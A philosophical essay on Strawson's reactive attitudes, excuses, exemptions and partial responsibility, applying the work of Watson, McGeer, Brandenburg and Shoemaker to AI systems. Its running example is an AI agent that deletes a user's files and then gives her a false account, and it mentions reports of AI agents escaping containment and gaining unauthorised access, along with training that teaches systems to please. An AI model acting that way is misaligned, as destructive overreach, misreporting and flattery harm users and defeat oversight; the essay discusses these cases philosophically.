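# Excuses, Exemptions and Partial Reactive Attitudes Toward AI

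## Resentment, excuses and exemptions in Strawson's account

"Reactive attitudes" is the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's term for feelings such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and hurt, which people have in response to the good or ill will that others show toward them or third parties. Many philosophers now use the idea to explain moral responsibility. On their view, to hold someone responsible is to be ready to feel these things about how that person treats others. But people do not feel them toward everyone. Most adults do not resent a two-year-old who bites or a delirious patient who shouts abuse at a nurse, and they would think less of someone who did.

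AI systems are a newer case. They converse, advise and carry out tasks, some of what they do harms people, and people get angry with them. One might class the machine with the two-year-old and call the anger a mistake. To judge whether that is right, and how much of the anger it would rule out, we need to know what happens when people rightly stop resenting someone. Strawson's account is the usual place to start.

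### Why resentment follows the will behind an act

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson tried to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, though he said he did not know what the thesis was. Those he called optimists held that blame and punishment are justified even if determinism is true, because they steer behaviour in desirable directions. The pessimists replied that usefulness is the wrong sort of justification. They thought punishment must be deserved, and that this requires a kind of freedom that determinism excludes. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists had left something out, but thought they had tried to supply it with bad metaphysics. To find what was missing, he turned from punishment, which people can inflict with some detachment, to what people feel when someone wrongs or helps them directly.

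In Strawson's example, someone who treads on another person's hand by accident, while trying to help, may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt or a wish to injure. But the victim will generally feel a kind and degree of resentment in the second case that he would not feel in the first. Gratitude works the same way. A benefit calls for thanks if another person meant it for me out of goodwill, but not if it was an accidental by-product of his plans. Sometimes the attitude is the entire injury, as with a deliberate insult, which harms the victim only by showing what someone thinks of him.

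Strawson holds that people demand some degree of goodwill or regard from those they deal with, and that they feel resentment when they see that demand flouted. Resentment responds to what philosophers call the quality of an agent's will, meaning the concern for others, or lack of it, that the agent's conduct expresses. Robert H. Wallace (2019), in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, uses a car to illustrate the limits of such reactions. Someone whose car turns out to be defective may well be upset, but she cannot be genuinely indignant at the car, as she can at a colleague who has been disparaging the rest of the office.

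The same demand also has an impersonal form, indignation, which is resentment felt on someone else's behalf, and a self-directed form, the guilt or sense of obligation people feel when they apply the demand to themselves. Strawson thought human beings keep or lose all three forms together. He called a person who resented injuries to himself but never felt indignant for anyone else a moral solipsist, and he questioned whether such a person is possible.

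### Excuses and exemptions

Resentment can be out of place for two different reasons, and Strawson sorted the pleas people offer into two groups to match. The first group includes "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "He didn't know". It also includes "He couldn't help it" when the explanation is that he was pushed, that "He had to do it", or that "They left him no alternative". Philosophers now call these pleas excuses. They concern the injury and don't affect the agent's standing. A man who treads on someone's hand by accident is still an ordinary adult from whom others may demand goodwill, and his excuse is that he didn't fall short of that demand this time. Offering and accepting excuses is a normal part of getting along with people because, as Strawson observes, things go wrong and situations are complicated.

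A plea of this kind gives a reason to drop resentment rather than merely causing it to fade. Gary Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of a 1987 essay, gives the example of someone jostled in a crowd. She may feel no resentment because she is tired, or because years in a big city have hardened her. Neither fact bears on whether the jostling was rude, but the thought that the other person had himself been pushed does, because it removes the appearance of disregard. Watson adds that a justification ("he knew what he was doing, but it was an emergency") also gives a reason to drop resentment, though in a different way.

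The other group of pleas concerns the agent, and Strawson divided it in two. Some pleas cite a passing state, such as that the agent "wasn't himself", had lately been under great strain, or was acting on a hypnotist's earlier suggestion. Strawson discussed these only briefly, remarking that we shall not resent the man he is for what was done by the man he is not, "or at least we shall feel less". He was more interested in pleas that cite a standing condition. The agent is "only a child", has a severe mental illness (Strawson's phrase is "a hopeless schizophrenic"), has had his mind systematically warped, or acts from sheer compulsion. In these cases the circumstances were normal and the agent was himself, but he is, in Strawson's terms, either psychologically abnormal or morally undeveloped. Both kinds of plea are now called exemptions. An excuse leaves the demand for goodwill in force and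 denies that the agent flouted it, whereas an exemption lifts the demand.

Strawson's 1962 vocabulary has aged badly, and philosophers working on disability and neurodiversity have also criticised him for excluding people with mental disorders as a class. One of them, Jules Holroyd, attributes this to Strawson's making responsibility depend on existing practice, according to Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025). The worry is roughly that if our practice determines who counts as responsible, the people it wrongly excludes have little to appeal to. Machines raise a related difficulty because we have hardly any settled practice toward them to consult.

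### The participant stance and the objective attitude

Taking the participant stance toward someone means treating them as the other party to a relationship and being open to resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings in dealing with them. Strawson says that when an exemption holds, people tend to move toward what he calls the objective attitude. They see the agent as an object of social policy or a subject for treatment, something to manage, handle, cure, train or simply avoid.

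Strawson's objective attitude can include repulsion, fear, pity and even some kinds of love. It cannot include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger, or the love that two adults feel for each other. If we regard someone wholly in this way, we can fight him, talk to him and negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. By this standard, a user who argues with a chatbot over a proof is either pretending to reason with it or no longer regards it wholly objectively.

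People can also take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults. They do so to escape the strains of involvement, to help with policy, or out of curiosity, but Strawson thinks they cannot keep it up for long. His main claim about determinism rests on this limit. He argues that no theoretical conviction could lead people to take this attitude toward everyone all the time, and that when they do take it toward a particular person, it is never because they believe determinism is true.

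It is harder to say how sharply the participant and objective attitudes exclude each other. Strawson calls them "profoundly" opposed, but in the same passage he allows that they can coexist to some extent, even in a single situation. Jonathan Bennett, whose sympathetic exposition Strawson praised, tried to work out how far they are incompatible, and why, and by his own account failed. He hoped his failure would prompt Strawson to give a better answer, but it did not. The question matters for anyone who wants to keep part of the participant stance and drop the rest.

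### Watson's explanation: blame as address

Strawson's account explains excuses well. If resentment is a reaction to ill will, evidence that there was no ill will removes the reason for it. The account explains exemptions less well, and Watson's essay begins from this gap. He points out that a child can be spiteful, a psychotic person hostile, a sociopath indifferent, and a person under strain rude. All of them show what resentment is supposed to respond to, yet we exempt them. So our response must depend on something besides the quality of the agent's will.

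Strawson cannot explain these exemptions by saying that exempted people are not responsible for what they do, as Richard Holton points out in *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes on Watson. For Strawson, being responsible just is being someone toward whom people take the participant stance, so saying that a child is not responsible only restates that we do not take that stance toward the child. Watson saw a further danger, which is that Strawson's rivals would complete the theory with their own explanations. They could say that the exempting conditions are the ones in which determinism becomes apparent, or the ones in which blame does no good.

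Watson's own proposal stays closer to Strawson. On his view, resentment and indignation express a moral demand, and it makes sense to address such a demand only to someone who can understand it as one. The exempting conditions are those in which a person lacks this understanding. A toddler, for example, does not yet grasp what someone who reproaches her is demanding. Wallace sets out a later version of the argument, which he credits to Colleen Macnamara. Responsible agents are candidates for praise and blame. In the form of reactive attitudes, praise and blame are communications, normally directed at the person praised or blamed. To be a candidate for them, one must therefore be able to understand what they communicate.

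Philosophers disagree about what counts as understanding, and the disagreement bears directly on machines. Macnamara, as Wallace reads her, requires that the person blamed be able to feel the right response, which for blame would be guilt. Wallace thinks it is enough to know what the right response would be, because people often know what they should feel without feeling it. An agent that could describe remorse accurately and say when it was called for, but could not feel it, would pass Wallace's test and fail Macnamara's.

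### Robert Harris

Watson then tests the proposal on a real murderer, Robert Harris, whose case was reported in the *Los Angeles Times*. Harris and his brother hijacked a car from two sixteen-year-old boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris promised to leave them money for it, and one of the boys wished him luck. As the boys walked away, Harris shot one in the back, then chased the other down a hill, killed him too, and laughed. Fifteen minutes later he was eating the boys' lunch and mocking his brother for being too sick to join him. Even his fellow inmates on death row planned a party for the day he died.

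Harris invites resentment if anyone does. But he had cut himself off from moral demands, and Watson thought that anyone who addressed them to him could expect "icy silence" or "murderous contempt". If people are exempt whenever moral demands don't get through to them, then someone could become exempt by being evil enough, which is absurd.

Michael McKenna's answer, which Wallace reports, is that the capacity is what matters and Harris had it, because he had to understand the community's values to mock them. This seems right, though Wallace thinks it misses part of our response. He imagines a boy who cheats at baseball and does not care when the others call him out. After a while they stop penalising him and just refuse to play with him. They still judge that he is at fault, rather than too young or too ill to blame, but they no longer address the demand to him. So one part of blame can lapse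 while another remains, even when the wrongdoer is fully responsible.

Harris's childhood raises a different problem, because readers who learn about it usually still blame him, but uneasily. He was born early, after his father had kicked his mother in the stomach. His father beat all the children, and his mother came to blame Robert for the abuse she suffered and kicked him away when he reached for her. His sister remembered him as the most sensitive of ten children, a boy who cried when Bambi's mother died. At fourteen he was sent to a youth detention centre for stealing a car. He was raped there several times and twice tried to kill himself. Watson describes a mixture of sympathy for the child and antipathy toward the man, along with the disquieting thought that one might have turned out the same.

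Holton notes that it is far from clear that the address reading can explain this, because Harris's ability to understand a moral demand depends on how he is now, whatever his childhood was like. The unease also doesn't seem to be a belief that his past compelled him. Watson says we think "No wonder!" and not "It had to be!" Holton is less sure that this answers the incompatibilist, whose real objection might be to causes rather than compulsion. Craig Agule holds that blame and sympathy are both fitting toward wrongdoers with terrible histories, meaning that each correctly represents something about them, but that the two conflict as responses. On his view, the puzzle is less whether such a person was responsible than how, and perhaps whether, to blame him. An AI system also has a history that others made for it, and a plea based on that history would need to be treated separately from any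 plea about what the system can understand.

### Strawson's later list

Decades later, Strawson returned to the conditions of responsibility in little-read replies to critics, which De Mesel (2022) discusses in *Taking the Straight Path*. The most important is a two-page reply to Rajendra Prasad from 1995. Strawson had argued that determinism cannot undermine resentment because it does not imply that any of the usual pleas holds. Prasad objected that determinism might undermine resentment by itself, and that if Strawson was claiming only those pleas could do so, he was assuming what he had set out to prove. Strawson conceded the point entirely and directly listed what it takes to act freely and, in the relevant sense, responsibly. The agent must be under no overwhelming internal or external compulsion, and must have the opportunity and the material and mental resources to do otherwise. Ideally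 he also knows what he is doing, is aware of other possibilities, and chooses in the light of his beliefs, preferences and attitudes, including his moral attitudes.

De Mesel argues that this list gives the conditions under which the concept of responsibility applies, while the reactive attitudes explain why human beings have the concept. He also holds that, for Strawson, an agent's conduct can show good or ill will only if the agent meets the conditions of responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with Watson's example of the spiteful child. On De Mesel's reading, the child's spite is not ill will in the relevant sense, whereas on Watson's it is ill will that we have reason not to resent. Watson's description seems closer to how people see the spiteful children around them.

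Prasad's objection shows that the 1962 list of pleas need not be complete. Strawson was thinking only of human beings, so an AI system could be an unsuitable target of resentment for some reason he had no cause to mention. The later list does not explicitly require that the agent be able to feel guilt or understand a reproach, so a system might satisfy much of it and still fail Watson's condition.

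Strawson does not treat exemption as all or nothing, although what he calls his "crude dichotomies" can give that impression. He describes the exempted agent as "incapacitated in some or all respects for ordinary interpersonal relationships", and says that parents cannot take either the participant or the objective attitude toward a young child in a pure form. Watson writes that an exemption can be temporary or permanent, global or local, and he later divided responsibility itself into two kinds. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files and then gives her a false account of what happened. She may accept that resentment is out of place but might still disapprove of what it did, or demand its reasons, and neither response is obviously confused. Calling an AI system exempt therefore leaves open whether it is exempt from every reactive attitude or only from some.

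## Children and the half-suspended stance

The relationship between parents and young children is Strawson's clearest example of one that fits neither the participant stance nor the objective attitude. He wrote that a small child is "potentially and increasingly capable" of the full range of human and moral attitudes but not yet truly capable of them. Parents therefore compromise between the two stances, and over the years they manage the child less and involve themselves with the child more as they would with an adult. Strawson wrote that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances," and that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult.

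Strawson used the word "half-suspension" for a psychoanalyst's attitude to a patient. The analyst sets ordinary resentment aside in order to treat the patient, but the treatment is meant to make this unnecessary. Philosophers now apply the word to parents as well, though the two cases differ. A parent's whole attitude to a child shifts over many years, while a therapist may suspend resentment about one kind of behaviour and still rely on the patient to turn up and cooperate like any other adult.

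Strawson also used the example of children to support his case about determinism. A child becomes responsible gradually and unevenly, but there can hardly be borderline cases of an act being determined, in any sense relevant to the thesis of determinism. So what makes her responsible as she grows up can't be that her behaviour stops being determined.

### One misdeed at three ages

Suppose a girl tears up her brother's drawing because he has annoyed her, and then says the dog did it.

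If the girl is three, a parent will take the paper away, frown, and point out that her brother is crying. Brandenburg (2019), in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, describes adults' reproach toward very young children as mostly expressing feeling and giving direction, with explanations added once the child can understand them. The girl can tell from the frown that something is wrong. Her story about the dog barely counts as a lie, and we would worry more about a parent who still held it against her a week later than about the girl.

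At eight, she knows that the drawing mattered to him and that the dog didn't do it. Her parents can now ask why she did it and expect an answer. They can be disappointed about the lie in particular, and insist that she apologise and try to make up for the damage. Their anger may be real, but they allow for her still losing her temper before she can control it, and a lasting grudge would be out of place.

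When she is fourteen, explaining to her why it is wrong to destroy other people's things would be faintly insulting. As Brandenburg notes, parents of older children tend to reproach them without explaining, because the children already know the standard. Her brother may resent her, and she may have to earn back his trust. She is probably still not fully to blame, since a child can have a reasonable grasp of moral standards and still fall short of what most theories require for full blame. How much she is to blame also depends on the situation. She might be almost fully to blame for lying to her brother and much less so for forwarding a classmate's photograph under pressure from older friends.

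As a child grows up, adults' responses to the child grow stronger, but they also change in kind. From the start, adults disapprove of some of what the child does, sometimes at full strength. They begin to demand reasons later, and to feel resentment later still.

### Whether feelings come in fine enough degrees

Gradual responsibility is a problem for one way of developing Strawson's ideas. Response-dependence, which the philosopher David Shoemaker has defended, holds that people are responsible because reactive attitudes toward them are fitting, much as a joke might be funny because amusement at it is fitting. If fitting attitudes explain responsibility, and responsibility varies in small steps, then the fitting attitudes should vary in small steps too.

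Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, sets out Shawn Wang's objection, known as the Granularity Challenge. Heru and Henry each steal from Ann. The thefts are equally wrong, but Heru is slightly less morally competent than Henry, so he seems slightly less responsible. Ann's resentment might differ between a competent adult and a young child, but it is too coarse to reflect the small difference between Heru and Henry. If responsibility is fine-grained and feelings are coarse, then facts about feelings cannot determine how responsible someone is. Wang finds indirect support in research on how people report their emotions, which suggests that people distinguish their emotions only roughly.

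Carty accepts that responsibility comes in fine degrees and denies that emotions are coarse. An emotion has several components, including attention, bodily feeling and readiness to act, and each can vary by small amounts. He cites work on fear in which the response closely follows a threat's size, speed and distance from safety. People need to react differently to a large bear and a small venomous snake, and a crude fear response would often lead them to do the wrong thing. He extends the point to resentment through half-suspension. As a child grows, her parents gradually adjust how much her good or ill will matters to them, and the strength of their reactive attitudes can change accordingly. On his revised formula, someone is blameworthy to a certain degree because she is a fitting target of reactive attitudes to that degree.

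The reply works better for the child than for the thieves. A parent has years to adjust, while Ann has to react to two nearly identical men. Evidence about fear does not show that her anger could differ between them. Carty claims only that such differences can sometimes produce matching differences in feeling. A defender could go further and say that slightly less anger fits Heru even if Ann cannot manage it. But then it is less clear how her responses, rather than Heru's competence, explain his lesser responsibility. Both sides still accept that responsibility can be partial.

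### Reproach that helps to build the capacity

On Watson's account, people are exempt when they cannot understand a moral demand. This leaves small children in an odd position, because they partly understand. In Brandenburg's example, a four-year-old on a train gets so excited that he starts shouting at his father about everything he sees and shoving his shoulder. His father, properly annoyed, tells him to look around at the people he is bothering. The boy looks around wide-eyed and whispers for a quarter of an hour, then starts shouting again as the train nears a big station.

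The boy cannot yet notice by himself that other passengers want quiet and act on it. Brandenburg concludes that he doesn't deserve blame, which, as she uses the word, attributes ill will or disregard to someone already able to respond to the reasons he ignored. But he can respond to reproach, which conveys that he did something objectionable without accusing him of ill will or disregard. She calls an agent "reproach-responsive" if being reproached makes the moral reasons he neglected more salient to him, now or later, and may move him to act on them. She also rejects the suggestion, which she finds in Manuel Vargas's work, that adults only pretend to hold young children responsible. Parents sometimes act stern while trying not to laugh, but often their annoyance is real, even though they aren't blaming anyone.

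Reproach can help even where nobody expects lasting improvement. Brandenburg describes a documentary in which Louis Theroux meets Earl, a man with a severe brain injury, who bursts in and abuses his mother until she cries. Theroux asks whether he has just lost a video game, which he has, and says he should apologise. Earl replies that she doesn't care. Theroux looks pointedly at the crying woman, and Earl looks too, then goes over, apologises and hugs her. On what Brandenburg admits is an optimistic reading, the reproach let Earl respond to her distress in the moment, though he may be no better at noticing it the next day.

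Victoria McGeer's *Scaffolding Agency* (2018) makes the stronger claim that reactive attitudes help to create and maintain the capacities that make people responsible. On her account, resentment is a response to an offence and also a demand for an answer. The wrongdoer may show remorse, the victim may then forgive, and forgiveness makes the wrongdoer more confident that he can do better. Someone who angrily says "you could have done otherwise" is partly exhorting the wrongdoer, and the exhortation helps to make the statement true. McGeer holds that the target need only be susceptible to this influence, "experienced as a form of moral address".

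Gogoshin (2023), in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, objects to this requirement. It may assume some of what it is meant to explain, since a person who experiences a rebuke as moral address, and not just unpleasant noise, seems already to have some feeling for moral reasons. This problem is less worrying for children, who from infancy soothe others in distress and so have something to build on. Brandenburg objects instead that if susceptibility is enough, the boy on the train deserves blame as much as a colleague who shouts through a meeting, because both would respond to being told off. McGeer tends to merge the message that someone can already do better with the message that he can become able to, and Brandenburg wants to keep them separate.

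For McGeer, a person who can benefit from exhortation is already a responsible agent, so treating them as one does not exaggerate their responsibility. In an earlier article, *The nurturing stance*, Brandenburg proposes that we hold such people responsible for something other than the act. Neither philosopher quite holds the view, which many parents would recognise, that we treat people as slightly more responsible than they are and they grow into it.

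Brandenburg's main case is psychiatric care. Baston (2022), in *The Nurturing Stance, Moral Responsibility, and the (Implicit) Bias Blind Spot*, illustrates it with a patient who throws a chair across a room. The clinician holds the patient responsible while believing she was not in control. Brandenburg resolves the puzzle by distinguishing two senses of "can". Someone who has never studied Chinese cannot speak it now, but can in the sense that she could learn. Similarly, the patient could not control herself when she threw the chair, but she can develop the control she lacked. She is therefore responsible for developing it and for the effort she puts in, but the act itself does not warrant resentment. If she ignores the demand to develop that control, blame may become appropriate.

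Hanna Pickard, who raised the puzzle about clinicians, offers a different solution, "responsibility without blame". As Brandenburg presents it, Pickard separates being responsible from being an appropriate target of blaming attitudes, so the patient can be responsible for throwing the chair even though blaming her for it would be wrong. This fits clinicians' reports better than Brandenburg's account does, since they say they hold patients responsible for the behaviour itself. Brandenburg's account does more to explain why blame would be wrong, namely that the patient could not have acted better at the time. Both accounts leave room for firmness. Svirsky, in *Holding Responsible Reconsidered*, describes a parent who holds a five-year-old responsible for not teasing his sister by enforcing the rule, without needing to resent him. *Answerability Without Blame?* also gives a practical reason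 for restraint, arguing that blame which judges the whole person tends to end moral conversation and that this is especially damaging in therapy.

### What criticism can change in an AI system

In the earlier example, an AI agent deletes a user's files and gives her a false account of what happened. She tells it off, as the parents told off the girl. Whether this resembles bringing up a child depends on what the telling-off can change.

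Many such agents are built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that its developers set through training. Talking to the model does not ordinarily change the weights. The user's criticism becomes part of the text the model processes, and for the rest of the conversation the agent may apologise, look for a backup and check before it deletes anything. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes requests to the model as "stateless", meaning that the model retains nothing from earlier requests, so the surrounding software has to supply the context each time. If nothing else stores the exchange, the effect of the criticism ends with the conversation.

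This makes the agent look more like Earl than like the boy on the train, which gives some support for reproaching it, since reproach was a sensible way to treat Earl even if he learned nothing lasting from it. But the agent also has to respond to the complaint as reproach. Brandenburg remarks that anger at a dog probably conveys only a threat or a command, and the user's complaint might work on the agent in the same way. An unfair complaint is one way to test this. McGeer counts it as a proper reactive exchange when the accused person answers blame with indignation because he thinks he did nothing wrong. An agent that apologises just as readily for files the user deleted herself gives no sign of having grasped a reason. An agent that checks the log, admits its own deletion and disputes the user's comes closer to showing that it has. Even then, its behaviour wouldn't settle whether it experiences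 the complaint as moral address.

Some products also store information between conversations. The agent might save a note to ask a particular user before deleting her files, and read it the next time she logs in. People with poor memories keep notebooks, so a lesson stored in a file can still count as learning. But the lesson is usually narrow. It records what one user wants, and the agent may be no more careful with anyone else's files. The improvement is also lost if she erases the note.

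Later training can change the system more deeply. Depending on the product and on what its users have agreed to, a developer may use ratings, conversations or reports of failures to adjust the weights, which can make the system generally more careful with files. Of all these changes, this one most resembles the development of a child's character. But the complaint is one item among a great many, and engineers decide whether to use it and what to reward. A paid reviewer could have the same effect by marking the transcript as bad without addressing the system at all. The boy on the train, by contrast, learned from his father's annoyance because he had some idea of what it was about. Training on people's approval can also teach a system to please them, which in a child we would regard as a failure of upbringing.

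If a successor model behaves better because its developers studied what the old one did wrong, it seems more natural to say that the company has learned than that the model has reformed. Similarly, a younger sister has not reformed if she behaves well because her parents learned from their mistakes with the first child.

Whether any of this is growth of the same agent depends partly on what we count as the agent. If it is the model, only further training changes it, not a user's scolding. If it is the whole product, including its stored notes and updates, it can improve over years, though much of that improvement is the work of the people who maintain it. Continuity matters even though hardly any adult remembers being scolded at three, because the scolding altered dispositions that the same person went on using and could later reflect on. An existing model that is trained further has some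 of this continuity, and a model trained from scratch under the same name has much less.

Brandenburg's nurturing stance also requires effort from the one who is to improve. A patient can practise controlling her temper, even if she depends on her clinicians for guidance. An AI agent can save a note, or perhaps suggest that someone restrict its permissions, but it usually can't arrange its own retraining. Its developers are the ones who can make it more careful, so the demand to do better should be directed mainly at them. A user who patiently corrects a chatbot for its own good usually does little to help it improve.

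The comparison with upbringing can also mislead in the other direction, because a system might acquire the relevant capacities without anything like a childhood. Children need years of correction because they start with so little. A language model trains on text containing an enormous number of quarrels, apologies and explanations of why something was wrong, and developers can train it further on written principles. When first deployed, it might therefore already have an adult's understanding of why people shouldn't destroy others' work and lie about it. McGeer's criterion would not rule this out, since it concerns what an agent is susceptible to, not how it became so. If a system did have the full set of capacities, half-suspension would be the wrong attitude to it, because that attitude suits agents whose capacities are still developing.

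A language model's moral capacities seem likely to be uneven too, but in a different way from a child's. A three-year-old who tears up her brother's drawing may be upset by his crying well before she can say why tearing it up was wrong. A language model can explain well why it was wrong, but whether it has any state like being upset is an open question. Parents express disapproval first and ask for reasons later, which follows the order in which children develop. That order may not suit a language model, which could be asked for reasons from the start.

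### Minors, and who draws the line

The idea of AI as a child has a legal counterpart. After reports that AI agents had escaped containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems, Burgess wrote that one can imagine people treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. He mentions this in passing and doesn't work out rules for the middle stage. For now, he holds owners ultimately responsible for their agents.

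The stages have some appeal, because they allow for a status between tool and person. But the law can fix an age of majority because most children become competent at roughly the same age, without being redesigned. AI systems don't mature on a schedule, and an update could make one more capable in some respects and less reliable in others. Unlike a child's guardian, an AI system's owner would also have built its dispositions and might sell its services. If courts ever shifted part of the fault from the owner to the system, the owner would have a financial interest in declaring it mature.

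Carla Bagnoli (2021), in *The objective stance and the boundary problem*, builds on Strawson's remark that people also adopt the objective attitude for reasons of their own, whereas most discussions treat it as a response to what the other person can or cannot do. She considers people who adopt it for self-protection, convenience or political advantage, and does not think this is always wrong. The objective attitude can be considerate, since it shields people from expectations they could not meet. But one party imposes it on the other, and it lowers the other's standing even when there are good reasons for it. Managing a person who is owed an argument can wrong her. Bagnoli therefore holds that the boundary between the stances is open to challenge. People who are treated objectively can claim responsibility for themselves, and their resentment is one way they win recognition.

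Her account of motives applies quite easily to AI. A company whose agent has caused damage has a reason to describe it as acting independently, but may prefer to call it software when someone asks what the agent is owed. Because she is tired of being angry, a user may decide that the system is only a program. None of these motives is evidence about the system.

The part about wronging someone is harder to apply to AI, because it assumes that exclusion can injure the one excluded. A person wrongly classed as incompetent can argue back, and the quality of her argument helps show that the others were mistaken. An AI system can argue back too, but its developers can train it to insist on its own responsibility or to disclaim it, so its protest alone is much weaker evidence than hers.

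## Three kinds of responsibility and the people who have only some of them

On Watson's early account, people are exempt if they cannot understand a moral demand. That explains when we should stop demanding things of someone, but leaves open what else we may think of them. Watson took up this question in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), where he argued that "responsibility" refers to two different things and that a person can have one without the other.

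He was replying to Susan Wolf, a critic of the view that people are responsible for whatever expresses their real selves. Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father. JoJo is happy to be who he is and approves of the desires he acts on, so his cruelty expresses his real self. But his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Matthew Talbert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, points out that in her argument JoJo is excused because of this inability, and that his upbringing matters only because it caused the inability.

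Watson agreed that holding someone accountable takes more than finding that an act expresses who he is, but he denied that judging people by what their conduct expresses is superficial. If a man's meanness comes from what he values, we can attribute it to him as a fault, and in doing so we learn something important about him. Watson called this kind of responsibility attributability. Accountability involves making demands of people and responding adversely when they fail to meet them. Because adverse responses can hurt, Watson held that they are fair only if people had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Lack of control therefore matters a great deal to accountability, but it matters to attributability only when it shows that the conduct was not really the agent's own, as it might in a case of hypnosis.

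Watson illustrates the difference with a colleague of Peter van Inwagen's, who denied that people are morally responsible but still called someone's behaviour shoddy. Van Inwagen thought this inconsistent. On Watson's view, calling conduct shoddy finds fault with the agent but doesn't imply that he deserves adverse treatment. The colleague could therefore consistently call the behaviour shoddy while rejecting accountability, but not while rejecting every kind of responsibility.

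The weak point is Watson's use of sanctions to explain accountability. In The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a commentary on the essay, a philosophy graduate student objects that people blame the dead, who cannot suffer from it, and those who don't care what others think of them. If so, the unpleasantness of blame cannot be what makes accountability distinctive. Shoemaker partly avoids this problem because he distinguishes kinds of responsibility by the feelings that belong to them.

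### Mixed feelings as evidence

Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) is about "marginal agents", people whom others find hard either to hold fully responsible or to excuse completely. Someone with moderate or late Alzheimer's disease may be unable to make good decisions about her future but still be kind. Her family may admire her kindness while no longer asking her to justify what she does with her money. Shoemaker explains in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018) that most theories put such a person either inside or outside the community of responsible agents, and usually outside. He thinks our mixed feelings are more accurate than the theories. If some responses to her seem right and others seem wrong, that is probably because they are responses to different qualities, and she has only some of them.

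Shoemaker traces the trouble to Strawson's phrase "quality of will", which philosophers have interpreted in three ways. Some take a person's will to be her character, others her judgement about reasons, and others her regard for other people. Shoemaker proposes that each interpretation describes something we respond to.

Suppose a friend promises to drive your mother to a hospital appointment but goes to a football match instead and leaves her waiting. You may think less of him for being the kind of man who does this. You may want to know why he chose the match over her, and wish he had judged better. You may also be angry at how he treated her. With an ordinary adult these responses usually occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart. Shoemaker assigns each to a different kind of responsibility.

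Attributability concerns character. Its feelings are admiration and disdain, along with related feelings such as esteem, awe, contempt and hatred. Shoemaker distinguishes feelings mainly by what they move people to do. Admiration includes a feeling of uplift and a view of someone as admirable, and it makes people want to be like that person. They admire the person's "deep self", which consists of the things the person cares about emotionally and the values the person has committed to. This kind of responsibility requires only that someone have a deep self. In *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's book, Talbert (2016) notes that animals and very young children may lack a deep self, and that someone can have one without being able to recognise moral reasons.

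Answerability concerns judgement, and its central feelings are regret and pride. People feel these about their own decisions. Toward others, the counterparts of regret include disapproval, disappointment and irritation, and those of pride include approval and appreciation. Regret is a painful sense of having decided badly, which moves a person to decide differently in future. It makes sense only if she could have weighed the alternative. So Shoemaker thinks that when we ask someone why she did something, we are asking why she did it instead of not doing it. A person who can say what attracted her to an act but cannot see anything as a reason against it cannot answer that question.

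Accountability concerns regard for others, and its feelings are anger and gratitude. By anger Shoemaker means the emotional part of resentment and indignation, which includes heat and aggression. The angry person sees the offender as having slighted someone and is moved to confront him and demand that he acknowledge what he did by taking up the point of view of the person he slighted. Only someone capable of empathy can therefore be accountable. Shoemaker takes empathy to be both emotional, feeling what others feel, and cognitive, seeing their interests and concerns as possible reasons. He thinks regard is more like perception than judgement. The friend may simply not have thought about your mother standing there, without ever deciding that her time was worthless.

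Shoemaker holds that an agent can have any of these kinds of responsibility without the others. Even an ordinary adult can be responsible for a single act in one of these ways but not another. For example, someone who plays a hurtful joke on a whim may be a proper target of anger even though the joke reveals nothing about his character.

Whether a feeling is fitting is a separate question from how harshly anyone should act on it. In the review *Responsibility from the Margins*, Abelson reports that Shoemaker uses this distinction to keep free will out of his theory. Free will might affect how severe a response the offender deserves, but that is a further judgement. Abelson expects some readers to reply that our tendency to get angry at slights doesn't show that we ought to.

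Shoemaker's method is somewhat circular. Our mixed feelings suggest the theory, and he then tests it by asking whether it predicts them. The test has more force when the theory predicts a pattern readers had not already noticed. The psychology is also open to question. Shoemaker treats the feelings as syndromes that exist in all cultures and tend to persist even when people judge them mistaken. Christopher Bennett (2019), in *Shoemaker on sentiments and quality of will*, argues that Shoemaker has not established the empirical claims on which a division into three would rest.

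### Psychopathy and the part empathy plays

Psychopathy is the most disputed case. Clinicians diagnose it partly from a person's emotional life and dealings with others. People with the condition tend to be superficial, self-important and manipulative, and to feel no remorse and little empathy.

On Shoemaker's theory, a psychopath is fully attributable. His cruelty comes from what he cares about and values, so disdain for him is fitting even if he cannot see why cruelty is wrong. He is answerable only in a reduced sense. He can judge some courses of action better than others, as a thief does in choosing which house to rob. But he barely sees facts about how things look to his victims as reasons, so when asked why he hurt someone instead of leaving her alone, he has little to weigh in favor of leaving her alone. He is not accountable, because he lacks the empathy that regard for others requires.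 To be angry at him is to demand that he appreciate what he has done to someone, and Shoemaker sees no point in communicating that demand to him.

Talbert finds one consequence of Shoemaker's theory odd. Because disapproval belongs to answerability, the theory allows us to disdain a psychopath for cruelty but not to disapprove of him for judging that other people's interests count for nothing. Most people who call someone cruel also disapprove of his judgements. Shoemaker says he doesn't mean to police emotion words, so perhaps he would let us say that we disapprove of psychopaths, but add that this feeling differs from our response to the bad judgement of someone who could have judged better.

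In an earlier article, Shoemaker said that psychopaths can understand other people's emotions but fail to share them. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, argues that this puts Shoemaker in a dilemma. A psychopath who understands that his victim is terrified should be able to see that other people treat her terror as a reason not to hurt her, so it is hard to say that he is blind to moral reasons. If he instead sees the reasons and is merely unmoved by them, he escapes blame just by not caring, which seems too easy.

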